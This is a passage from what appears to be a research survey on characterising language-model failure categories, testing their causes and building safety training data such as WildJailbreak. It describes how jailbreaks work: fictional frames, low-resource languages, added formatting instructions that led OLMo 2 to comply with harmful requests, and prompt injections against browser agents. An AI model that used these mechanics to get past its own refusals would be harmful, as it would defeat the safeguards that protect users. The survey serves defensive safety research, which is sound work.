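But small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 often denied correct sums when asked to confirm them. Murray and colleagues tried 60 wordings of one such question and collected 20 answers to each.

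| Wording | Answers that denied the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7 true? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Please confirm. | 95% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it valid that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Isn't 2+5=7? | 0% |

The model answered "no" every time to more than half of the 60 wordings, and never to 16 of them. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting. The answer also depended on the numbers being added. With the plain wording, the model rejected most small sums but tended to accept those in which the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. The description "the user asks for confirmation of a correct sum" fits nearly all the prompts and has a failure rate of about 65% over all the wordings, but it is little help in predicting the result for any particular wording. A test that used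 only a few wordings could have produced a rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Rahn and colleagues tested the Russian-language category about the drawbacks of Paris on fresh prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku blamed migrants in 29.2% of its answers. Their query generator wrote a new prompt from the category's description for each answer, so luck shouldn't inflate this figure the way it inflates a search's best scores. However, the same generator had also written the prompts for the search.

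The researchers then had a language model write five alternatives for each of the description's four attributes, such as Ukrainian instead of Russian, Rome instead of Paris, or tour guides instead of tourists. All 20 substitutions lowered the failure rate. The researchers also removed attributes at random from the category in which Claude Opus 4.1 suggested crimes as business ideas, and the average score fell as they removed more. The searches had evidently found more than vague labels for broad weaknesses, but a description that works best in exactly one form is also narrow.

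A very detailed description can pass a fresh-sample test almost automatically. The category of more than ten attributes that drew insults from GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 9.1, and its lowest-scoring example scored 8.4. The category from Query-Category Iteration averaged 3.4, and its examples ranged from −3.7 to 8.7. Rahn and colleagues note that the generator's prompts become more alike as a category becomes more specific. New prompts from a ten-attribute description are therefore close to copies of the old ones, so testing them is much like sampling more answers to the same prompts.

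The context around a prompt can also change the result. Besides adding system prompts, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3's tendency to deny facts about inventions. Placing almost any earlier exchange before the question weakened this tendency, even when the exchange contained the same mistake. A description tested on single prompts may therefore overstate how often the model fails in the middle of a conversation.

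### When people apply the descriptions

Even a correct description helps only if people can tell which inputs it covers. Mozannar and colleagues taught people IntegrAI's descriptions of where GPT-3.5-turbo does well and badly, but the teaching did not make them more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone.

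They reused the same descriptions and asked 20 people to say, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the model, would not, or were uncertain. The participants then learned the descriptions and judged the same questions again, and 18 of them did better (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 11 percentage points for people with a graduate background in computer science and 20 for the others. Some people remained poor at the task, and one scored only 25% after teaching.

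| Questions | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Questions that no taught description covers | 0% | 63% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions may explain less of the improvement than they appear to. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the taught descriptions, and the right response to them was apparently "uncertain". Participants could hardly have known this before the teaching, when their accuracy on these questions was zero. A rise from zero to 63% on these questions would add about 16 points to the overall score, which is as large as the typical gain. The study had no group that judged the questions twice without teaching, so it can't show how much judging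 the questions a second time helps.

Participants had learned that the model does well on questions about sociology, and they seem to have applied this to moral scenarios, where their predictions got worse. They expected the model to fail in 16 of their judgements about moral scenarios before teaching and in only 3 afterwards, although the model had got those questions wrong. They also became more pessimistic about the model's performance on statistics and machine learning, probably because of a description about mathematics and quantitative calculations.

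Stringham and colleagues consider these to be mistakes in matching questions to descriptions. That seems right for moral scenarios but less so for statistics, where many questions do involve calculation. Statistics was also one of the subjects where GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5. An error ratio of 0.5 still means that the model gets two thirds of the questions right, so the participants may have correctly applied a true description to questions that were exceptions. A description of a category with a moderate failure rate can therefore be accurate and still mislead people about single cases.

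The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. In a pilot, Stringham and colleagues trusted only two of six crowdworkers to have understood the task, even after rewriting the instructions. Ordinary users may therefore gain less from such descriptions.

### From wrong answers to refusals

Neither Stringham and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues studied safety failures. Murray and colleagues did so only in their search for wrongful refusals. Rahn and colleagues studied broken rules, but they measured how often a behaviour occurred for only a couple of categories, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4 inventing a childhood. The safety description with the most independent tests in this report is a handwritten one, "the request is in a low-resource language". It held up in new languages on small open models but much less well on commercial ones.

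Safety failures would need a different pass mark. Johnson and colleagues required a 20-point drop in accuracy, which makes sense for a model that often misses an object. But if a model breaks its rules on 4% of harmful requests, a category would need a failure rate of 24% to pass. The school-assignment category in the last section would not pass, although its 12% failure rate is three times the 4% rate for controls. A ratio or a significance test suits rare failures better than a fixed gap.

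Descriptions of safety failures may pass such tests less often than descriptions of image errors, because rare failures make it easier to mistake a common feature for a cause of failure. Suppose that a model fails on 2% of harmful requests and that 30% of those requests ask for a numbered list, which has no effect. Among 1,000 failing prompts, about 300 will ask for a list. They form a large and coherent group, but the model fails on only 2% of the requests that ask for a list, the same rate as for the rest. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study could at least see the model's successes within each group and its overall accuracy, while a proposer that is given only successful jailbreaks has neither.

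Developers may also have little practice running such tests on categories defined by meaning. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular text projects on a platform for sharing model evaluations and found 17 kinds of criteria for grouping inputs. Nearly all used existing labels or simple programs, such as ones that measure text length or search for certain words.

The sensitivity to wording in Murray and colleagues' arithmetic example would matter more for safety because, as with the low-resource languages, an attacker can try many versions of a request and needs only one to work. If a model always failed on some wordings in a jailbreak category and never on others, as it did with the sums, the category's average would badly understate the danger from a determined attacker. A tester could write several wordings of each harmful request and report both the average failure rate and the share of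 requests for which at least one wording made the model fail.

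## Does a description name the cause of the failures?

A description can predict failures on new inputs without naming their cause. Here, an attribute of a prompt is a cause if adding or removing it changes the failure rate while the rest of the prompt stays the same. A predictive description may name an attribute that only correlates with the real trigger, an artifact of the search that collected the prompts, or only one of several attributes that together trigger the failures.

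### An attribute that travels with the trigger

Murray and colleagues found that the open model Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Its training data contains several examples of the assistant declining to give technical details of that phone. The model seems to have learned to refuse when the phone's name appears, rather than when a user asks for confidential information.

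Suppose most of the refused questions in a team's collection are about the iPhone 13's specifications. A proposer might write "the user asks for technical details of a product". This description would predict refusals on new prompts from the same collection, but it would wrongly flag questions about other phones and miss a question about which colour of iPhone 13 to buy.

Holding other attributes constant helps to separate the effects of each one. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refuse harmless requests when the prompt assigns them a persona, such as a member of a religious group, and controlled for the model, the task and the wording. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. If one persona appeared mostly in sensitive tasks, a simple count of refusals would overstate its effect. But researchers can only control for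 attributes they have thought to record.

Attributes of training data often occur together because the same person chose them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the curator's intent as the common cause of the task in a data set and the persona in which its answers are written. The data doesn't determine which of the two a model should learn. On this account, training shifts the model's persona on every prompt, including prompts on topics the data doesn't cover. The cause of the failures would then lie outside the prompt, and a description of the failing prompts might only reflect which prompts somebody had tried.

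### A trait of the search

The word "invisible" in Perez and colleagues' questions is an extreme case of a search affecting the wording of the prompts. Milder cases are harder to spot. Three of the categories that Rahn and colleagues published include an attribute about numbering or listing the answer. They cover prison survival tools, grey-market car businesses, and funny names for women's courses, a request to which Claude Sonnet 4 gave sexist answers.

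Requests for lists may make bad answers more likely. However, the language model that wrote the attributes was instructed to cover each prompt's formatting, so many categories would include a formatting attribute even if formatting had no effect. Rahn and colleagues' test of removing random attributes doesn't show whether the request for a list mattered. To find out, a tester could remove only that attribute and generate new prompts.

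Comparing separate runs of a search such as SURF also helps, because an attribute that recurs from different starting points is less likely to be an accident of one run. It could still come from something all the runs share, such as the model that writes the prompts.

### A combination reported as one attribute

Suppose a tester writes each harmful request in four versions, with or without a fictional frame and in either a high-resource or a low-resource language. The failure rates in this example are invented.

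| | Not fiction | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 3% | 5% |
| Low-resource language | 8% | 40% |

Fiction alone adds 2 percentage points to the 3% baseline failure rate, and the language alone adds 5. If the effects added up, the rate with both would be 3 + 2 + 5 = 10%. The actual rate is 40%, so the remaining 30 points come from combining fiction with the language. With 200 separate prompts in each condition, the 95% interval for those 30 points would be about 21 to 39.

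The size of the combined effect depends on how one expects separate effects to combine. If they multiply, the prediction is 3% × (5/3) × (8/3), or about 13%. If their weights add on the log-odds scale, as in the classification model of Zhong and colleagues (2024), the prediction from the other three cells is also about 13%. Either way, most of the 40% remains unexplained.

If the four cells are equally large, prompts that fit the description "the user presents the request as fiction" have a failure rate of 22.5%, compared with 5.5% for the other prompts. The description would easily pass a test on new prompts drawn in the same way. But in real traffic, where perhaps one fiction prompt in 100 is in a low-resource language, the failure rate would be only 5.35%. When a description omits half of a combination, its failure rate depends on how often the omitted half is present.

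A real safety failure of this kind appears in OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the model sometimes complies with a harmful request if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In a test of 120 such prompts with 100 answers each, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. The rate was low without the added instruction.

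Neither the harmful request nor the word limit alone describes the failure. The model refuses most harmful requests, and many harmless prompts contain a word limit. Safety tests that send only the harmful request would miss this failure. A proposer that compares these failures with refused harmful requests would probably return "the user restricts the form of the answer", which distinguishes those two sets but is useless for sorting ordinary traffic.

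### Editing one attribute at a time

The most direct test of a cause is a paired edit, in which the tester changes one attribute of a prompt and compares the model's behaviour on the two versions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this for accept-or-reject decisions, not safety failures. For each input, a program writes one version that promotes a concept and another that removes it, then looks for concepts that affect the decision without the model mentioning them.

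It uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose two versions got different results. Suppose that a tester sends 200 harmful requests with and without a fictional frame, and that 30 fail only with the frame and 10 fail only without it. The other 160 pairs give the same result both times and say nothing about the effect of the frame. The test statistic is

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If the frame made no difference, a value this large would occur in about 0.2% of tests. The frame caused an estimated 20 extra failures in 200 requests, or 10 percentage points.

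The weakness of paired edits is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of gender therefore seems to come from changing any words at all.

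They therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text. The amount of text changed matters because, on one question about patient care, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from altering 5% of the text to 60%. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study's edits of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests on two Llama models remained significant. All five were on the smaller model and involved adding expressive language.

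The comparison can still detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's. But the comparison could have missed small effects, because the 120 tests used only 100 patient descriptions and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

A safety team would need a control suited to each attribute. A fictional frame may add a paragraph to a request, so the control should add a paragraph of similar length that isn't fiction. Translating a request changes every word, so the team could compare a translation into Somali with one into French.

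A smaller edit doesn't always solve the problem. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, has a language model edit suspect patterns out of a text. The model is told not to replace a phrase with a near-synonym, which would leave the pattern in place, and is allowed to make a somewhat larger edit if necessary. Similarly, changing "novel" to "short story" wouldn't remove a fictional frame, but removing the frame completely would also remove its characters, setting and length.

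Language models also make unrequested changes when they edit. *RATE* (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during training. Rewriting a text to change its sentiment, then rewriting it again to change the sentiment back, did not restore the original scores, so the rewriting model must have altered other things, such as grammar or tone. A tester could compare the text after one rewrite with the text after two, since both versions would then contain the rewriting model's unrequested changes.

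Selection also distorts the results of paired edits that start from known failures. Some of these prompts will pass on the next try without any edit, so a tester who samples only the edited version may credit the edit with the improvement. Sampling new answers to the original prompt as well avoids this mistake.

### Dividing the failures among several attributes

The number of prompt versions needed to test every combination of attributes grows quickly, from four for two attributes to 32 for five. Even with all the results, it isn't obvious how much of the failure rate to assign to each attribute. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses Shapley values for this, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it together.

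TRUE looks for patterns in wrong answers to reasoning questions, not in safety failures. A language model compares the target model's reasoning on these questions with a correct solution and proposes failure patterns. The system then adds chosen patterns to questions that the model answered correctly, removes or simplifies them in questions that it got wrong, and recalculates the right answer where necessary. The value of pattern i is

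φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

K is the number of patterns, S runs over every set of patterns that excludes i, and v(S) is the result when the patterns in S are present. The formula averages the effect of adding pattern i over all possible orders of adding the patterns.

For the invented failure rates, fiction adds 2 points in English (3% to 5%) and 32 points in the low-resource language (8% to 40%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 17 points. The low-resource language adds 5 points without fiction and 35 with it, so its value is 20. The two values sum to the full rise of 37 points from 3% to 40%, but 30 of those points occur only when the two attributes are combined, and the method splits them evenly. A developer who saw only the Shapley values might expect fiction in English to add 17 points instead of 2. Shapley values should therefore appear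 next to the failure rate for each combination.

Yang used five patterns for each group of similar questions. The highest value, 0.37, was for calculating areas in a group of school mathematics questions. Repeated runs with 5 to 40 questions produced fairly similar sets of patterns, with an average overlap (shared patterns divided by all distinct patterns) between 0.59 and 1.00. The order of importance was much less stable, with an average Kendall's τ between 0.00 and 0.71, so the ranking seems too uncertain to use for deciding which pattern to repair first.

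Some of the patterns, such as "overlooking constraints", also describe the model's reasoning instead of the question, so they can't be used to sort new prompts.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

An attribute can also be a cause in the sense that examples in the training data taught the model to respond to it. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to find such examples. They applied it to the roughly 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's instruction data, the prompts and answers its developers used to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

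A language model first writes ten attributes for each training prompt and ten for each training answer. A program embeds them and uses k-means to sort the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. For a failing prompt and its answer, TURF then works as follows:

1. A judge lists ten attributes of the answer without knowing which rule it broke. Murray and colleagues hide the rule because a judge that knows it tends to write empty attributes such as "didn't follow instructions".
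2. Another judge, which does know the rule, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these, the program finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data.
4. It counts how many of the matching training prompts fall into each of the 25,000 clusters.
5. It assigns each attribute of the failing prompt to its nearest cluster. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

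Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF matched "the response provides extensive code examples" with "the query employs highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which had 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from a single set of coding exercises.

The 831 is a raw count, and TURF doesn't correct for how common each cluster is. If 60% of all training prompts used formal vocabulary, 831 hits would mean a lift of only 1.4. A cluster that large is unlikely, because the 9.4 million prompt attributes are spread over 25,000 clusters, an average of 376 per cluster, or about 0.04% of the prompts. With 831 hits, even a cluster 100 times the average size would have a lift of about 20.

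Raw counts are also hard to compare. For example, Tülu 3 generated claims that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models. The suspected trigger for this failure had only 212 hits in the training data, but those were nearly all of the 220 prompts about the model's identity.

Even a high lift would show only that formal vocabulary and code appear together in the training data. The coding exercises probably share other attributes, and one of those might be the real trigger. Testing a suspected trigger requires changing it, as Murray and colleagues did for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas.

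One of Tülu 3's mathematics sets contains LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python algebra tool. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may invent the tool's output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to the questions in a different mathematics test without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong.

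Because the questions were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that LaTeX triggers the behaviour. A control that inserted some other unneeded markup would make it stronger. Another experiment used a different model as a control. When 1,500 logic questions were given the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B hardly changed. The effect therefore probably comes from Tülu 3's training and not from harder questions. For a third behaviour, models were also retrained on rebalanced data. None of these behaviours is a safety failure, though the same method could trace one in any model with public training data.

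Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's failure to refuse harmful requests with added formatting instructions. The failure appeared during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. Before that stage, the model refused such requests almost every time, with or without the formatting instructions. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,341 pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers, measured in the model's internal activations, matched the unwanted change in behaviour. The top pairs were consistently harmful requests for which the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

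Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining the model cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.63% to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 reduced it to 1.66%, but made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. The mislabelled pairs were therefore a cause of the failure, although no description of the failing prompts would have mentioned them. Someone with only the description might have blamed competing objectives, Wei and colleagues' idea that instructions about form can conflict with safety. That may still explain why the added instruction matters, but it wouldn't have led anyone to the faulty data.

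### Does a developer need the cause?

A developer may not need to know the cause of failures if the description predicts them, at least while the inputs stay the same. A content filter or a warning to users works if the description picks out risky prompts, whatever the reason they are risky. Finding the cause takes more tests, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. But if new users write prompts in which the described attribute no longer occurs with the trigger, the filter will start to miss failures, and the developer won't be able to tell from the description.

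The objection is weaker for repairs, because a repair aimed at the wrong attribute can miss the trigger. In the invented two-by-two example, a developer who believes fiction is the cause might train the model on harmful requests in English fiction. The failure rate there is 5%, only 2 points above the baseline, so the training has little to improve. The 40% rate for fiction in a low-resource language might hardly change, and the model might begin to refuse harmless stories.

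But a repair doesn't always need an exact trigger. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked OLMo 2's preference pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, without considering formatting. Removing just 3,000 pairs on this basis cut the rate of harmful answers to 3.48%. They then added instruction-following to the ranking, to match the trigger more closely, and concluded that this made it worse, but the combined ranking did better in three of six settings and worse in the other three. The toxicity ranking probably worked because the fault lay in toxic accepted answers, whatever instruction came with the request. Removing pairs with formatting instructions would have discarded a lot of useful data and probably kept many of the mislabelled pairs.

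## How is a failure category turned into training data?

A developer who has tested a description on new inputs can use it to collect training examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the response that the model should have given. The work usually has four steps:

1. Collect or generate prompts that fit the description.
2. Remove prompts that don't fit it and prompts that are too alike.
3. Write the desired response to each prompt.
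4. Add harmless prompts with the same surface form, and helpful responses to them.

A request's surface form, such as its language or a fictional frame, is how it looks apart from what it asks for. If the training data has no harmless prompts with the same surface form, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in stories may learn to refuse any request for a story.

The developer should also set some prompts aside for testing before training starts. Anthropic's open-source agent A3 does this automatically. It generates queries that could provoke a known unwanted behaviour, then divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set designed to differ from the training queries.

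### The four kinds of example in WildJailbreak

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. The dataset dates from 2024, but it is still a useful example because companies rarely publish their safety training data and the researchers documented each step. Each prompt is either harmful or harmless, and either plain or adversarial (disguised with jailbreak tactics).

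| Kind | What the prompt looks like | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | A direct request for something harmful | 50,050 | A refusal that suggests alternatives |
| Plain harmless | A harmless request that sounds dangerous or touches a sensitive topic | 50,050 | A helpful answer |
| Adversarial harmful | A plain harmful request, disguised | 82,728 | The refusal written for the plain version |
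| Adversarial harmless | A plain harmless request, disguised in the same way | 78,706 | A helpful answer |

GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful prompts from a list of 13 kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech, with five handpicked examples of each. A program then removed prompts that shared too many word sequences with others, and a classifier removed those that posed no harm. The final set has 50,050 prompts, which is exactly 13 × 3,850, so the researchers probably kept the same number for each kind of harm, regardless of how often models fail on it.

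GPT-4 also wrote the plain harmless prompts. Some use alarming words innocently, such as a question about exterminating pests, and others ask about a sensitive topic for a legitimate reason, such as how to avoid dealing in stolen art.

A program drew two to seven tactics at random from the 500 most common clusters of tactics that the researchers had found in user logs. GPT-4 or the open model Mixtral then disguised a request by rewriting it with those tactics, which included fictional framing, invented rules and irrelevant detail. Random combinations can produce disguises that no user in the logs had tried, but the program never drew from the other 5,188 clusters, about 91% of the total.

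The rewriting model sometimes left out a tactic it was instructed to use. A developer who counts examples by tactic should therefore have a validator check which tactics each finished prompt contains, instead of relying on the instructions.

One filter removed disguised harmful prompts that had drifted from the original request, and another removed those that were no longer harmful. In a separate test on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, these filters cut the average number of attempts per successful jailbreak from 3.64 to 2.46. The researchers also removed some of the prompts with overused openings such as "Imagine".

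For the adversarial harmless prompts, they reversed the harm filter and kept only prompts it rated as low-risk. The filter, a classifier, agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of adversarial ones. Its mistakes are probably most damaging here, because a harmful prompt rated as low-risk may enter the training set with a helpful answer, which teaches the model to comply with a jailbreak. At least three people checked that each prompt in the small test set was harmless, but doing the same for 78,706 training prompts would be expensive.

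### Writing the desired response

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write the refusals and instructed it to be as helpful as possible while refusing, for example by warning the user and suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal. They reused each refusal for the disguised versions of the same request. This avoids the risk that the jailbreak makes GPT-3.5 comply instead of refusing. However, the refusal ignores the disguise, so a user who really wanted a story is not offered a harmless one.

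More recent work also trains on the reasoning behind an answer. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to replace the original answers to harmful requests with new ones that contain reasoning followed by a final answer. Its primary training data consists of questions designed to cause errors in a model's reasoning. An early template for these questions included a fixed prefix, which the final version omits. This seems wise, since a model can learn to react to a phrase that appears only in one kind of example.

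Poor responses can undo the benefit of good prompts. The WildJailbreak researchers found that their general training data contained answers that began with a refusal and then complied, so they removed all refusals from it. They also tried adding publicly available safety datasets made for preference training, and trained the model to imitate each preferred answer. The resulting model complied with 66.0% of a benchmark's plain harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained on no safety examples. They suspect many preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but still not good.

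For AI agents, the right response may be to stop and check whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to do so, rather than refuse. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) analysed 170 unsafe runs by 12 models and matched each recurring failure pattern with a safe behaviour and a possible safeguard. Weak reasoning about authority was the most common cause, with 48 runs. A developer could use such a list to instruct whoever writes the responses, but not to select new inputs.

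### What the harmless prompts contribute

To measure the effect of each part of WildJailbreak, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on different parts, mixed with ordinary instruction data. The model trained on all four kinds of example refused 1.6% of 250 harmless test prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model trained on only the harmful examples refused 54.4%. The test prompts came from the same process as the training data, so the rates could differ for prompts from real users.

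The plain harmless prompts made less difference. On XSTest, a separate test that includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words, a model trained on both harmful and harmless plain prompts refused 6.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 10.4% for a model trained only on the harmful ones. The style of a jailbreak is apparently much more likely than a few alarming words to make a model refuse a harmless prompt.

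Harmful and harmless prompts aren't perfectly matched even in WildJailbreak. The words "I want you" occur about 11 times per 100 adversarial harmful prompts and 4 times per 100 adversarial harmless ones, while "imagine you are" occurs about 8 and 15 times. A model could use such differences as weak cues. Writing each story frame twice, once around a harmful request and once around a harmless one, would remove most of these differences.

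WildJailbreak has almost as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. The best ratio for another category probably depends on how often ordinary users write prompts of that form. Many people ask for fiction, so a model that learned to refuse it would annoy far more users than one that learned to refuse encoded text.

### Dividing a budget between categories

A developer with several categories has to decide how many examples to collect for each. A simple rule is to divide them in proportion to the failures each category causes in deployment, which depend on its share of traffic as well as its failure rate. Take three invented categories and a budget of 1,000 examples:

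| Category | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 requests | Examples if all failures are equally bad | Examples if a failure in C is 50 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 40% | 80 | 423 | 127 |
| B | 2% | 5% | 100 | 529 | 159 |
| C | 0.01% | 90% | 9 | 48 | 714 |

If all failures are equally bad, category C gets the fewest training examples because so few requests fit it, even though it has by far the highest failure rate. Category B gets the most, even though the model handles 95% of its prompts properly.

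The proportional split is best if each doubling of a category's examples prevents the same share of its failures. One more example in a category with F failures and n examples then prevents a number of failures proportional to F/n, so the total prevented is highest when F/n is equal for all categories. But if 100 examples were enough to fix any category, giving C only 48 would be a mistake.

Severity should override frequency when a single failure could cause grave or irreversible harm, such as help with a biological weapon. In the last column, the developer multiplies C's nine failures by 50 before dividing the budget, which raises C's share from 48 examples to 714. The developer has to choose the factor of 50 by judgement, because it can't be calculated from failure counts.

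Attackers are another reason for the mix of training data to differ from current traffic. They look for weaknesses like C, where nearly every attempt succeeds, and may share what they find. If C's share of traffic rose tenfold to 0.1%, it would cause 90 failures per 100,000 requests, more than A causes.

The inputs to the calculation may also be unreliable. In a sample of 100,000 requests, only about ten would fit C, and with a count that small the true figure could be anywhere between about 5 and 18. Failure rates can rest on even fewer requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, reports attack success by type of harm. For a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the rate was 27.8% for privacy and property, based on one test request, and 6.1% for harm and misuse, based on 103. The researchers warn that many of their subcategories contain only one to five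 requests. A developer who divided a budget in proportion to these rates would give a large share to privacy and property because of a single request.

Collecting prompts that currently fail takes more work than the table shows. To find 529 failing prompts in B, the developer would have to test about 10,600, compared with about 1,060 for A and 53 for C. B's low failure rate may also mean its description is too broad. If the failures come from a small part of B, the developer would need far fewer tests to find them with a narrower description.

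### EvalTree: choosing data from a list of weaknesses

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding descriptions that are neither too broad nor too narrow, and tests whether they help in collecting training data. The failures in that test are wrong answers to mathematics and programming questions.

GPT-4o mini first writes the skill that each question requires. A program embeds these skills and uses k-means to divide the questions into two to ten groups, then keeps dividing each group the same way until it holds a single question. GPT-4o mini names every group by summarising the groups inside it. This produces a tree of skills, from a general one to very specific ones.

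A group counts as a weakness if the target model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on the group and on each of its subgroups with at least 20 questions. For example, if a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic within it, the program rejects "algebra" and searches further down the tree. Applied to safety failures, the same rule might reject "the user presents the request as fiction" and return "fiction in a low-resource language", if the collection contained both kinds of prompts.

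With a threshold of 40% accuracy, the method found nine weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B in mathematics and five of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B in data-science programming. For each new training example, a program picked one of the weaknesses at random and showed GPT-4o mini five questions from that category. GPT-4o mini then wrote and answered a new question. Each target model trained on 128 such examples.

| Target model and test | Before training | After training on data for its weaknesses |
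|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 mathematics questions | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 400 programming questions | 29.2% | 36.9% |

The gain in mathematics was 2.5 times the gain from 128 examples that GPT-4o mini wrote from a general description of the subject. The general examples therefore gave a gain of about 1.5 points, and the difference between the two methods is roughly 22 questions in 1,000. Luck in training is an unlikely explanation because the results are averages over five training runs. Data based on the weaknesses that Zeng and colleagues' method found also gave a larger gain than an adaptation of the 2022 proposer-validator method.

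In the experiment, every weakness had the same chance of being picked, regardless of how many errors it caused. Weighting weaknesses by their number of errors, as in the budget example, might have helped more, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) found a similar advantage for robots. It grouped an indoor navigation system's failures into types, such as failures near featureless walls. Training on 40,000 new samples from such places cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples collected evenly cut it only to 34%.

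EvalTree also shows why a listed weakness should be checked before it is used to collect training data. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of prompts about ethical and sensitive communication. About 20% of these prompts were toxic, compared with 5% across the site. When exactly one of two answers to these prompts was toxic, voters preferred the toxic one 87% of the time. The percentages suggest that this figure may rest on as few as 38 comparisons, but GPT-4 seems to have ranked low largely because it refused toxic requests. Training it on data collected to fix this weakness would have made it less safe.

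### What AI companies report

AI companies have used red-teaming results in training for some time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes recurring red-teaming exercises whose findings Meta added to its safety training data and tests.

More recent accounts describe automated loops. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains new agents against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that current agents fail against. Fortune (2025) also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* reports that, for GPT-5.6, the company trained a dedicated red-teaming model and used its attacks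 as training material. The attacks themselves can serve as examples in such a loop, so the company may not need to describe the category in writing before training starts.

Anthropic has given more of the work to AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods and training data for ten known kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. These agents started from failures that existing tests measure, so the categories were already defined.

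### Other uses of a category

Rahn and colleagues suggest that the categories their searches find could also be used to build classifiers that flag risky requests and to update the written rules for the model's behaviour. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers can use the failures they find to calibrate reward models.

A classifier doesn't change the target model, so a developer can deploy it quickly and remove it if it causes trouble. It suits categories with a high failure rate. In the budget example, a perfect classifier for C would flag ten requests per 100,000 to prevent nine failures, while one for B would flag 2,000 to prevent 100. Training the model is the better choice for B, because most people who send such requests already get a proper answer. Because C is rare, a real classifier for it would probably flag mostly false alarms,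 as a validator does when it searches real traffic for a rare category. The developer would therefore need to send flagged requests to a second check instead of blocking them.

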